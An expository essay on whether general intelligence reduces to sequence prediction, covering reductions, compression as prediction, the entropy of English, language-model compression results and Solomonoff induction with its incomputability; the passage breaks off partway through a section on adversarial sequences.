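# Can general intelligence be reduced to sequence prediction, and how much engineering would that leave to do?

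## The claim and what reducing one problem to another means

Sequence prediction means giving a probability to each possible next symbol in a sequence, based on the symbols so far. It is an old problem in statistics and information theory, and it became commercially important when companies began to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. After some further training, the same model can translate, write programs and answer exam questions. This success has strengthened the case for the idea, which a few researchers held long before, that general intelligence is mostly the ability to predict what comes next in any kind of data. If that is right, a field with no agreed definition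 of its goal could be guided by a single number that measures how well a system predicts. Critics answer that this number is easy to define and that the difficulty is in the learning algorithm, meaning everything that turns data into a predictor.

### What a predictor does, and what "general" adds

The most familiar example is a phone keyboard. After "see you" it gives a high probability to "tomorrow", a lower one to "soon" and almost none to "carburettor". Sound can be predicted the same way once a computer has stored it as a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. The next number is nearly certain in the middle of a steady flute note, and much less certain when the player changes notes. Temperatures read every ten minutes from a thermometer on a roof form a third kind of sequence. After a few weeks of readings, a predictor will expect a small rise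 at nine in the morning.

How well any predictor can do depends on the data. *Algorithmic Information Forecastability* (Amigo, Díaz-Pachón and colleagues, 2023) describes two extremes: nobody can forecast the flips of a fair coin, while anyone can continue an endlessly repeated 01 exactly. On the coin, a predictor can do no better than give each side a probability of one half. Most data of interest lie between these extremes.

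"General" means that one method handles the keyboard, the flute and the thermometer, instead of three separate programs, each with its own built-in knowledge. The method has to determine from the data whether it is dealing with words or temperatures. The technical term is "universal", and the notebook entry *Universal Prediction Algorithms* defines a universal method as one that applies equally to all the processes within some class and is not tailored to any one of them. A method can be universal for the class of sequences in which only the last few symbols affect the next one, and still never learn to continue the list of prime numbers.

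Many tasks that do not look like prediction can be turned into it. In the abstract of his tutorial *How to Predict (Sequences) with Bayes, MDL, and Experts*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter writes that most passive machine-learning tasks, including pattern recognition, classification and time-series forecasting, are sequence prediction problems in another form. For example, a classification task can be written as a sequence of photographs, each followed by its label, ending with a photograph that has no label yet. Predicting the next item in the sequence then classifies the last photograph. Passive tasks are those in which the learner's answers do not influence the data that arrive next, so the claim leaves out nearly everything that people would call acting.

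### Reduction and its overhead

Computer scientists have a precise name for this sort of rearranging. Problem A reduces to problem B if someone who already has a solver for B can use it to solve A. To find the median of a list of numbers, for instance, sort the list and read off the middle entry. The sorter does nearly all the work, and what remains to add is a single lookup. That remainder is the overhead of the reduction. For running time one can write it as

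T_A(n) ≤ q(n) · T_B(m(n)) + r(n),

where n is the size of the problem, T_A and T_B are the times needed for A and B, q is the number of times the method calls the solver for B, m is the size of the largest question it puts to that solver, and r is all the work done outside the calls. Someone who asks about engineering will want to count a further cost that the formula omits, the effort of the people who design what goes around the solver.

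The claim that A reduces to B is empty unless it limits the overhead, since the "addition" could otherwise contain a complete solution to A and never call the solver for B. If A needs only B and a small addition, then B must be about as hard as A, or harder. Computer scientists normally use reductions to show that a problem is hard, by reducing a known hard problem to it. AI researchers have borrowed the idea in the informal term "AI-complete", for a problem whose solution would also lead to a solution to the rest of AI. So if intelligence reduces to very good prediction with only a small addition, such prediction must be about as hard as intelligence, or harder.

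A penny-matching machine from the 1950s has about the smallest possible overhead. David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built it from telephone relays to play against people. The abstract of *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* describes the motive as an interest in computers that adjust themselves to a changing environment, which might be useful to a telephone company. In the game, each side secretly picks heads or tails; one player wins if the picks agree and the other wins if they differ. A player who can predict the opponent's next pick needs only one more rule, which is to choose the same side or the opposite one, whichever wins. But the game favors a predictor because there are only two moves, the result comes at once, and the opponent cannot see the machine's pick before making his own.

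The overhead was larger in *Discrete sequence prediction and its applications*, which presents a simple prediction algorithm called TDAG. Its developers first compared it with common data compression programs, which is a fair test of a predictor. They then used it to speed up computer programs as they ran, and report excellent results, which they got only after adapting the algorithm to the detailed requirements of that task. People did the adapting, and they would have to do it again for the next application. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether intelligence is more like the penny game or more like this second case.

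### Three claims that often run together

"Intelligence is prediction" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them is often taken as support for another.

The *ideal claim* is that a perfect predictor with a small addition would be generally intelligent. Its best-known form is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general agent. AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with reinforcement learning, as the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter* explains. Solomonoff induction is an ideal predictor that averages over all programs consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Reinforcement learning is training by reward. No experiment can test the ideal claim directly, because nobody can run the ideal predictor. Supporting it requires a mathematical proof that the combination does well across a wide class of environments, and an argument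 that "generally intelligent" ought to mean doing well there. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed defining intelligence as how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. A critic could reject that definition or show that the addition is not small.

The *priority claim* is that prediction is the best problem for researchers to work on. This does not follow from the ideal claim. For example, finding a median reduces to sorting, but some algorithms find it directly in fewer steps, so someone who cared only about medians would waste effort on perfecting a sorter. Judging the priority claim requires comparing how much general ability has come from a year's work on prediction with how much has come from a year's work on something else.

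The undated essay *The "right" problem for AI... a personal view* recommends copying the problem that an infant faces, and lists natural language understanding and machine translation among the "wrong" problems. It argues that language relies on commonsense knowledge, which people begin to acquire in infancy, so researchers need to understand that learning mechanism before they can expect human-level competence in language. Language models count against this advice, because they translate and converse fluently although nobody first built a machine that learns as an infant does. A defender could say that the models picked up common sense from text along the way. In that case the essay would be right that language requires common sense, but wrong about where a machine has to get it.

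The *training claim*, which language models have made famous, is that training on prediction produces general ability in practice. It is an empirical claim about particular learning algorithms and data, and it could be true even if nobody had developed the mathematics of ideal prediction. To test it, one trains a model on prediction alone and measures how it does on tasks that nobody trained it for. One also wants to know whether models that predict better are more able in other ways, and how much of a finished system's ability comes from the training and software that developers add later. The results were not obvious in advance. In a talk published by Antikythera, a speaker who worked on next-word prediction for phone keyboards recalls that the team expected it to be bad and did not think a statistical model could really predict next words. This recollection is weak evidence about the models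 themselves, but it suggests that people close to the work had not deduced the result from theory.

A person can hold any of these views without the others. For example, someone could accept everything Hutter proves about AIXI but doubt that any trainable system comes close to it, or be impressed by language models but expect the next advance to come from work on something other than prediction.

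### Tim Tyler's version

Tim Tyler made an early and unusually explicit case for the priority claim around 2010 and 2011 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI where he often commented. He wrote mostly about "stream compression", which means storing data in fewer bits as it arrives. A good predictor makes a good compressor, and vice versa, so for his purposes prediction and compression are nearly the same problem.

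Tyler divides machine intelligence into three parts. The first is forecasting what the machine will observe next, given what it has observed so far and an action it might take. The second is pruning the tree of possible actions. With ten actions available at every step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten actions, too many for any machine to forecast, so the machine has to discard unpromising branches early. The third is values, which the machine uses to rate the predicted outcomes of the remaining actions. It then takes the action with the best-rated outcome. Tyler thought that a good forecaster might even make reinforcement learning unnecessary for giving a machine its goals, because designers could write down directly how to rate the sensory data it predicts.

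He came to believe that prediction is the key part of intelligence, and that researchers can separate it out and solve it on its own. He gave three reasons for making it the target. Progress is easy to measure, by running the compressor on a broad range of data and checking how small the result is. The approach also breaks a daunting problem into pieces, which is often an important step towards solving it, and this piece looks easier than the whole. Perhaps most important to him, prediction is a recognisable software problem that immediately suggests ways to attack it, whereas the goal of building an intelligent machine does not.

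Tyler thought that compression came close to being the same thing as intelligence, but he denied that the two were identical. He called compression a promising approach without claiming to know that it was the best one, though his opponents sometimes took him to be claiming more. He conceded that few people were working on it and that newcomers would have to master a large amount of existing compression software before they could compete. His favourite comparison was between compression and lift, since engineers can use lift without copying an animal's wings, and he thought they could use compression without copying a brain. He used this comparison to argue against the proposal to reach machine intelligence by scanning a human brain and running the copy.

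The logic of reductions reveals a tension in this position. If pruning and values are a small addition, then forecasting must be nearly as hard as the whole of intelligence, and it is odd to recommend it as the easier part. If forecasting really is much easier, then much of the difficulty must be in the other two parts, and a lot of work would remain after forecasting was solved. Tyler's best reply is probably that "easier" means "easier to start on", since a problem with a clear statement and a score can be a better place to begin than a vague one even if the total work is the same. The parts are also less separate than the scheme suggests. Pruning already involves some of the values, because a program that discards branches early needs at least a rough idea of which futures are worth having. Other commenters objected that setting compression as a target does not show how to find the learning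 algorithm. Tyler could point to contests such as the Hutter Prize, which has paid for better compression since 2006.

### A restatement from 2025

Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, also treats prediction as the basis of intelligence, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about scores. In this framework, a system receives raw binary signals of unknown meaning, ten bits at a time, and must predict the next ten. It makes a single guess at each step, without assigning probabilities. Šprogar lists twelve requirements and hypothesises that any system with human-level general intelligence must meet them. For example, the system must start with no knowledge of its environment, be sensitive to the order of its inputs, recognise a familiar sequence when one bit is wrong, and finish each update within a fixed time, however long it has been running.

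Each requirement has its own test. In the generalisation test, the system receives patterns that appear, move one position to the right at each step and then vanish. It then receives a new pattern, 0001001000, and must output 0000100100. A fresh copy that has not received the earlier patterns must fail to produce this output. Tests with random inputs run 5,000 times, and the system must pass every run.

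Tyler wanted a score that rises as systems improve. Šprogar holds that external scores encourage people to build systems for the score, so he offers a filter that a system either passes or fails, and he does not present passing as progress towards general intelligence. Both think a general learner should start with few preconceptions, but Šprogar makes this an entry requirement. Large language models fail it because they start with everything they learned in pretraining. He acknowledges that adult humans fail it too, and thinks people could plausibly meet it only at the onset of cortical development.

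In trying to break his own tests, Šprogar assembled a learner from generic parts: a small neural network, some statistics on which input channels follow which, a switch between the two, and a built-in preference for explaining a change as a shift of the whole input. After he tuned it against its failures, it passed all twelve tests, but he does not consider it intelligent in any meaningful sense. Passing is therefore evidence of intelligence only if a system's designers did not know the tests, and nobody has yet reported such a system passing. Developers can tune a system to a pass mark, just as Šprogar fears they would to a score.

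The hypothesis is also harder to refute than he suggests. He says that a clearly unintelligent system that met all twelve requirements would overturn it. But the requirements are meant to be necessary conditions, and such a system would show only that they aren't sufficient, just as a fish shows that having a backbone isn't enough to make an animal a bird. A generally intelligent system that failed one of the conditions would overturn the hypothesis. A language model is the obvious candidate, if one accepts that it is generally intelligent.

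## How a prediction is scored and why the score equals a compressed length

Tyler's first reason for working on prediction was that progress is easy to measure. The usual measure is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit for a symbol given a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, and one more bit for each further halving. The loss is zero if the symbol was given a probability of 1. If it was given a probability of zero, the loss is infinite, and the total stays infinite however good the later predictions are.

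Suppose a model forecasts whether each day of a rainy month will be wet or dry. The first four days are wet, dry, wet and wet.

| Day | Weather | Probability the model gave it | Log loss (bits) | Interval left after the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | dry | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 3 | wet | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.525 to 0.625 |
| 4 | wet | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.535 to 0.625 |

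The total is 3.47 bits, more than half of it from the one dry day. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so 3.47 bits is also the log loss on the whole four-day sequence, to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.09.

### From predictor to compressor and back

The last column of the table comes from arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s that uses a predictor's probabilities to produce a compressed file. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first day, with dry at the bottom and wet at the top. The first day is wet, so the coder keeps the upper half. It then divides that half using the model's probabilities for the second day, keeps the lower part because that day is dry, and repeats this for the remaining days. Each step multiplies the width of the interval by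 the probability the model gave to what happened, so after four days the width is 0.09.

Any number in the final interval identifies the whole sequence, so the coder stores one with a short binary form. Here the four digits 1001 are enough, because every number whose binary expansion begins 0.1001 lies between 0.5625 and 0.625, which is inside the interval. Five digits are enough for any interval of width 0.09, because they divide the original range into 32 equal pieces, at least one of which must fit inside the interval.

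The decoder needs the same model as the coder. The stored number is in the upper half, so the first day was wet. The decoder gives "wet" to the model, gets the same probabilities for the second day as the coder had, divides the interval in the same place and reads off "dry". Storing four wet-or-dry days without a model would also take four bits, so the model has saved nothing yet. But rounding up to whole digits adds less than two bits to the entire file, however long it is. Over millions of symbols, the compressed length is practically the same as the total log loss, so each bit that a better predictor removes from the loss shortens the file by about one bit. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that neural networks have come to lead in lossless compression of text, images and driving video in this way.

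The conversion also works in reverse, so any compressor can be used as a predictor, though it can be an awkward one. We compress the past with each possible next symbol added and compare the lengths. If adding "wet" makes the file 1 bit longer and adding "dry" makes it 3 bits longer, the implied probabilities are in the ratio of 1/2 to 1/8, or 80% and 20% when scaled to add up to one. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, did this with gzip, a common file compressor, to fill in the missing right half of a photograph row by row. The result was incoherent and much noisier than a large language model's attempt at the same picture, partly because gzip saves space by finding repeated strings, which a test that adds one byte at a time can miss.

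### The part of the loss that nobody can remove

Even a perfect predictor has some loss on a source that involves chance. If ρ stands for the true probabilities of the source and π for the predictor's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E[−log₂ π(x)] = H(ρ) + D(ρ‖π).

The first part, H(ρ), is the entropy, the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the predictor's avoidable error. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so a predictor cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. For a bent coin that lands heads three times in four, a predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.75 loses 0.81 bits per flip on average, while one that gives heads 0.5 loses 1 bit, of which 0.19 was avoidable.

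A score shows only the sum of avoidable and unavoidable loss. A predictor that always assigns probability one half to each symbol loses exactly 1 bit per symbol on a fair coin, on the bent coin and on an endlessly repeated 01. That loss is unavoidable on the fair coin but entirely avoidable on the repeated 01. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the source, and researchers who knew the true probabilities of English text would not need to train a model on it. Finding a better predictor proves that some of the old loss was avoidable, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the loss was unavoidable.

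*Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) gives an extreme example, in which a billion zero bytes are encrypted with a standard cipher using the key "foobar". A very short program can produce the resulting file, but to anyone without the key it looks like noise, and compressing it would mean guessing the key or breaking the cipher. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string. If the generator is secure, the string has almost the maximum possible entropy to any predictor that runs in a reasonable time, although its true entropy is only the length of the seed. So the lowest loss a real machine can reach may be far above the theoretical minimum, and neither value can be determined from the score.

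### How predictable is English?

People have tried harder to find the lowest achievable loss for English than for any other source. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, made the classic attempt in 1951. He reduced English to 27 symbols, the letters and the space. With no knowledge of the language, the loss is 4.76 bits per symbol. Knowing how common each letter is lowers it to 4.03, knowing the frequencies of pairs lowers it to 3.32, and knowing those of triples lowers it to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for combinations of more than three letters, so he turned to a person to take account of much longer stretches of text. He explains in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics.

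In Shannon's experiment, a subject guessed each letter of a passage in turn until getting it right, and the experimenter recorded only the number of guesses for each letter. When the subject had seen the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. Shannon pointed out that the list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use the list to restore every letter. The shared model does the twin's job in arithmetic coding.

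It follows that the entropy of English cannot exceed the entropy of the guess numbers. If q₁ is the share of letters found at the first guess, q₂ at the second and so on, this upper bound is −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, and with 100 letters known it came to 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon also derived a lower bound, Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i, which came to 0.6. The lower bound is less secure because he had proved it only for an ideal predictor, who always guesses in the true order of probability. He argued from rough calculations that it was loose enough to cover human mistakes. He also had only one subject, so Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated the game with many more people, recruited online, in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*.

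Guess numbers also don't record confidence, since a correct first guess counts the same whether the guesser was nearly certain or barely preferred it. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (Cover and King, 1978), subjects bet instead. A player divides all her money among the 27 symbols and gets back 27 times her stake on the correct one, so staking a fraction p on it multiplies her money by 27p. Taking logarithms, her average log loss is log₂ 27 minus the average number of doublings of her money per symbol, so the experimenter can calculate it from her winnings. Mahoney reports that this method put the entropy at no more than 1.3 bits per character, which he thinks is too high because people overestimate the chance of unlikely events. His own simulations of Shannon's game with computer models, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*,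 suggested 1.1 bits or less.

Language models make the same kind of prediction, but they output their probabilities directly. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four fairly small models, with between one and eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on several kinds of text. On ordinary web text with 100 characters of context, the loss per character was within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had thought his own results were approaching a plateau at about that length, but the models' loss kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested, with no sign of levelling off. One simple explanation is that more context only helps to identify the kind of document. If so, the remaining entropy must be less than half a bit per character. Poems were harder to predict than web text or Wikipedia, and their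 loss did seem to level off.

These figures are upper bounds on the entropy, provided the model did not memorise the test passages during training, and they do not show how much further the loss could fall. Scheibner and colleagues also caution that the differences between genres may reflect what the models had seen in training. Their set of 93 characters, which includes capitals and punctuation, makes the problem slightly different from Shannon's, which used 27. Still, it now seems wrong to treat the entropy of English as a constant, since it depends on the genre and on how much of the text the reader has already seen.

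A model's expected loss can be calculated from its own probabilities, but a match between expected and actual loss does not show that the model is close to the floor. For three of the four models, the two figures agreed closely at long context. Scheibner and colleagues note that this would happen if the models were very close to the true distribution, but that it could also happen for other reasons. For example, the predictor that always assigns probability one half on a repeated 01 has an expected loss and an actual loss of 1 bit per symbol, yet all of that loss is avoidable.

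### A text model that compresses pictures and speech

If prediction is a general ability, a good predictor of one kind of data should be somewhat useful on others. Delétang and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on websites, books and computer code. They cut photographs into greyscale patches of 2,048 pixels, one byte per pixel, and audiobook recordings into pieces of the same length, making a gigabyte of each. They then used the model's predictions for arithmetic coding. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so anything it learned about a picture had to come from the current patch, and none of it carried over to the next.

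The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG is a standard format for images and FLAC for sound, while LZMA2 is a general-purpose compressor.

| Data (1 GB each) | Chinchilla 70B | Specialised format | LZMA2 | Chinchilla 70B with its own size counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 48.0 | 58.5 (PNG) | 57.9 | 14,048.0 |
| Speech | 21.0 | 30.3 (FLAC) | 29.9 | 14,021.0 |
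| Wikipedia text | 8.3 | – | 23.0 | 14,008.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives still lower figures for the model, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which do not match its results table. The model wins either way.)

This is a striking result for a model trained on text, though PNG and FLAC weren't very strong baselines, since LZMA2 narrowly beat both and isn't designed for images or audio. Not every model trained on text does this well. Much smaller models that the team trained only on Wikipedia expanded the image data to up to about twice its original size. There is also some overhead in the sense of the previous section. *LUMI* (2026) points out that a language model takes in text tokens and gives probabilities for text tokens, so somebody has to build an interface that converts pixels into tokens and the model's probabilities into probabilities for pixels.

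The result reverses in the last column, which includes the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and adding that to the compressed file makes the total about 140 times as large as the original. The model has to be counted because someone who receives the compressed file cannot decode it without the model. Mahoney also notes that if a contest ignores the size of the decompressor, an entrant can cheat by storing a copy of the test file inside it and "compressing" the data to nothing.

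On these figures, the model would begin to beat PNG after about 1.3 terabytes of image patches, when a saving of 10.5% of the data equals the 140 gigabytes taken up by the parameters. Whether the model's size should count against it depends on what one wants to know. Testing on data the model has never seen prevents cheating about as well as counting the size does, and the size is then of little use in judging how good the predictions are. Mahoney preferred to count the size because he wanted a public test file, so that anyone could check the results. Another option is to train the model on the file while compressing it. The recipient then needs only the training program to rebuild the same model step by step as the file unpacks, so the parameters don't have to be sent.

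Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for models that could beat standard compressors even with the model's own size counted. They trained networks of at most 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or a mixture, and tested them on a gigabyte of each from sources outside the training data. The best one compressed audio to 49% of its size, compared with 54% for FLAC. Training on all three kinds of data made a model only slightly worse at each. But the small models transferred very little to kinds of data they had not been trained on. A model that had seen no sound in training could not beat the standard compressors on sound, and the same held for the other kinds. In these experiments, the model that did transfer to new kinds of data was far too big to save space on a gigabyte once its size was counted.

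### Adding up different kinds of data

Compressed size works well as a score for a single kind of data. For the broad range of data that Tyler wanted, someone has to decide how much each kind should count, because the number of bits in a recording has little to do with how much of it people care about.

Text compresses to far fewer bits than recorded speech. *OmniZip* (2026) lists about 0.85 bits per byte for the best trained compressors on Wikipedia and about 3.6 for a strong method on recorded speech. If a test includes a gigabyte of each, making the compressed speech file 5% smaller saves slightly more than making the compressed text file 20% smaller. Yet most of the data in the speech file does not encode the words. Mahoney estimates that reasonably good compressed speech takes about 8,000 bits per second, even after discarding what listeners would not miss, while a transcript would need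 about 20.

Photographs are similar. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) observes that most bits of a digital image correspond to details that people cannot perceive. Some of these details come from the camera. Many astronomical images contain so much noise that no lossless method can halve their size, according to *Optimal Compression of Floating-point Astronomical Images Without Significant Loss of Information* (2010). *A Lossy Method for Compressing Raw CCD Images* describes the lowest digits of such pixels as white noise that contains no information, but in Shannon's sense they contain as much information as digits can. Recording the noise more finely adds more of these digits, which makes the file longer without changing the picture.

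Comparing two predictors on the same data removes part of this problem, because pure noise adds the same amount to both scores and cancels. The difference between the scores comes entirely from avoidable error, but that can include errors in modelling the noise itself. Suppose the random error in each pixel has a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels and a model assumes 4. Correcting that one number saves about 0.1 bits per pixel, or 1.2 million bits on a single 12-megapixel photograph. In a simple total, this small correction counts for more than perfectly predicting an entire novel of 500,000 characters, which would save about half a million bits at one bit per character.

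Averaging percentage improvements instead of adding bits keeps noisy data from dominating the result, but it undercounts progress on that data. If 3 of the 3.6 bits in each byte of speech were noise, a predictor that removed all the avoidable error would improve by only 17%. A fair comparison would use the share of avoidable error removed in each domain, but calculating that requires each domain's entropy, which nobody knows.

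Finzi and colleagues offer a more principled way to separate structure from noise. They consider all programs that run within a fixed time limit and choose the one that minimises its own length plus the length of the data encoded with its help. The program's length, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that a machine with limited computing power can extract from the data. The length of the encoded data measures what looks random to that machine. Searching all programs is impossible, so they estimated both lengths by training neural networks. In a large set of small images, more than 99% of the information was random. Web text had the most structure, with chess games in between. This fits the intuition that a bit of text is usually worth more than a bit of image. But the split changes with the time limit, and they warn that the structure in data with high epiplexity may not be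 relevant to a given task, so epiplexity can't be used to decide how much a domain ought to count.

Mahoney avoided the question by including only text in his benchmark, which uses the same Wikipedia data as the Hutter Prize. He argued that text has much less noise than images or sound, and that mixed collections lead people to write a separate specialised model for each file type. The broad test Tyler had in mind requires choosing a mixture, and a compressor that ranks first on one mixture may rank lower when the proportions change.

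## The ideal predictor and why no one can run it

Ray Solomonoff found a way to avoid choosing a mixture of data by hand. His ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, covers every source that a computer program can imitate and gives more weight to sources with shorter programs. He published it in the 1960s, after trying something more practical. In 1956, at the Dartmouth summer workshop on artificial intelligence, he circulated a design for a machine that would learn arithmetic from worked examples by noticing small, recurring arrangements of digits. In *An Inductive Inference Machine*, Solomonoff (1956) considered it fairly routine to check whether an arrangement helps with prediction, but called finding arrangements worth checking the "important, difficult problem". Solomonoff induction avoids that problem by checking every pattern a program can produce, which no computer can do.

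### A weighted vote among programs

The ideal predictor uses a hypothetical computer that reads its program as a string of 0s and 1s, prints 0s and 1s, and can imitate any other computer. To predict the next symbol of a sequence, the predictor runs every possible program and keeps those whose output begins with the data so far. Each remaining program votes for the symbol it prints next, and the vote of a program ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ. The table shows an example of this vote after the data 01010101, using only three programs with invented lengths.

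| Program | Length (bits) | Relative weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Print 01 four times, then 1 forever | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Print 01 four times, then 110 forever | 14 | 1 | 1 |

The symbol 0 gets 16 of the 19 units of weight, so its probability is 84%. If 0 does come next, the second and third programs no longer match the data and drop out. In symbols, the total weight behind a sequence x is

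M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

summed over the programs p whose output begins with x, and the probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). (Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one. Rescaling them fixes this.)

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the weights' preference for short programs from treating all programs of the same length equally. If all 100-bit programs count equally, a 10-bit program can appear among them followed by any 90 bits of padding, so it appears 2^90 times. A 13-bit program appears 2^87 times, an eighth as often. The weight 2^−ℓ is also the probability of typing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so M(x) is the probability that the computer prints x when its input is random.

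A program can consist of a decompressor followed by a compressed file, so the vote also covers sources that involve chance. For the bent coin of the previous section, the programs that matter contain an arithmetic decoder set to 75% heads and a coded record of the tosses. Keeping all the matching programs is also important, because predictors that use only the shortest description of the data can take exponentially longer to learn than the full vote (Legg, 2008, *Machine Super Intelligence*).

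### A limit on the total error

Suppose some program can calculate the probabilities, μ, of the source that produces the data. Let K(μ), the source's Kolmogorov complexity, be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Up to a constant factor, which the formulas below leave out, the vote is equivalent to a mixture of all such sources in which μ has weight 2^−K(μ). The mixture therefore gives any sequence at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the ideal predictor's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities by at most K(μ) bits, enough to describe the source once, however long the sequence is.

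A standard inequality turns this into a limit on the error in the probabilities themselves. For sequences of 0s and 1s, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

Σ E[(M(1|past) − μ(1|past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

where the sum runs over all time steps. (Rathmanner and Hutter add up the errors on both symbols, which doubles the right-hand side.) For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347 over an unlimited sequence. An error of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01 to the sum, so errors of that size or larger can happen about 34,700 times on average, and no more.

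When the source involves no chance, the predictor loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, and it can lose only about K bits in total. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that generates an endless film. If the program's shortest version is N bits long, the ideal predictor makes fewer than N mistakes and then predicts every later bit correctly. But a one-megabyte program has about eight million bits, so the predictor might make millions of mistakes first.

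The bound also doesn't determine when the mistakes happen, so someone using the predictor could never be sure that it had made its last one. A source could print a million 1s and then change its behaviour, with nothing in the earlier output to signal the change. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the ideal predictor gives a higher probability to a 0 after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because a program that switches at a million is shorter, though both probabilities are tiny.

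The complexity K(μ) also depends on which computer runs the programs. One computer can imitate another using a translating program, so the two complexities of a source differ by at most the translator's length. If that is 10,000 bits, the limit for our 1,000-bit source could rise from 347 to about 3,800. For any source, it is also possible to design a computer on which that source has a one-bit program. The difference between computers doesn't grow with the amount of data, but over a few thousand symbols it can matter more than anything in the data. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, credits Solomonoff with showing that one universal distribution can replace any computable prior "with almost the same resulting predictions", and the choice of computer accounts for part of that "almost". *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proposes learning which computer to use by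 spreading belief over many of them, but its ideal version is just as impossible to run.

### Why no computer can hold the vote

A program could print 01010101, then search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and print a 1 if it finds one. Mathematicians have looked for such a number since 1742 without finding one, so nobody knows whether the program would ever print that next digit. A proof could settle this case, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can decide for every program whether it will eventually finish, and the ideal predictor needs the answer for all of them.

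A computer can approximate M(x) by running more and more programs in rotation and adding each program's weight once it has printed x. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, explains that this gives better and better lower bounds. The running total comes as close to the true value as one likes, but we can't tell how close it is at any moment. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so its estimate is too low when the denominator is proportionally closer to its true value than the numerator is, and too high when the numerator is closer.

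### Giving up after an hour

A time limit would keep the search from getting stuck on programs that never halt. In the LessWrong discussion, Tyler suggested moving on to the next program whenever one had run for an hour, and said this would skip only "a few especially tedious and boring areas" of the search. Another commenter calculated how much waiting would remain. There are about 33.6 million programs of up to 24 bits, the length of three characters of text. If a tenth of them loop forever, the search would spend 3.36 million hours on them, or about 383 years on one computer.

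Tyler replied that he had been giving a computable method, not a fast one. He was right that a time limit makes the method computable, so incomputability alone is not a decisive objection to working on prediction. But the method still takes a long time to run, and a stricter limit does little to help. With one second per program, the loops take 39 days instead of 383 years, but allowing programs of 34 bits raises that to 109 years. At 64 bits with the original limit, a billion computers would need about 420,000 years.

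In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a better scheme, which gives short programs more time than long ones. In Levin search, a program of ℓ bits gets a share 2^−ℓ of the computer's time, so a program that needs t seconds finishes after about 2^ℓ · t seconds of searching, even if other programs never halt. A 24-bit program that needs a thousandth of a second would finish in under five hours. A 40-bit program with the same running time would take about 35 years.

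Levin defined a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's number of steps to its length. A 50-bit program that takes a thousand steps scores about 60, so it counts as simpler than a 24-bit program that runs for an hour at a billion steps per second, which scores about 66. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies a similar idea to the whole vote, halving a program's weight each time its running time doubles. In his thesis, Legg suggests either as a computable replacement for Kolmogorov complexity, and adds that few people would call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. These methods solve the problem of endless loops, but each extra bit of program length still doubles the search time. For the 1,000-bit source in the example above, Levin search would take about 2^1000 times as long as running the program.

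### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1985 that no computable forecasting method can succeed on every sequence, which limits how closely a faster, cleverer program could match the ideal. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence that it predicts badly by repeatedly computing its probabilities for the next symbol and adding the less probable symbol to the data.

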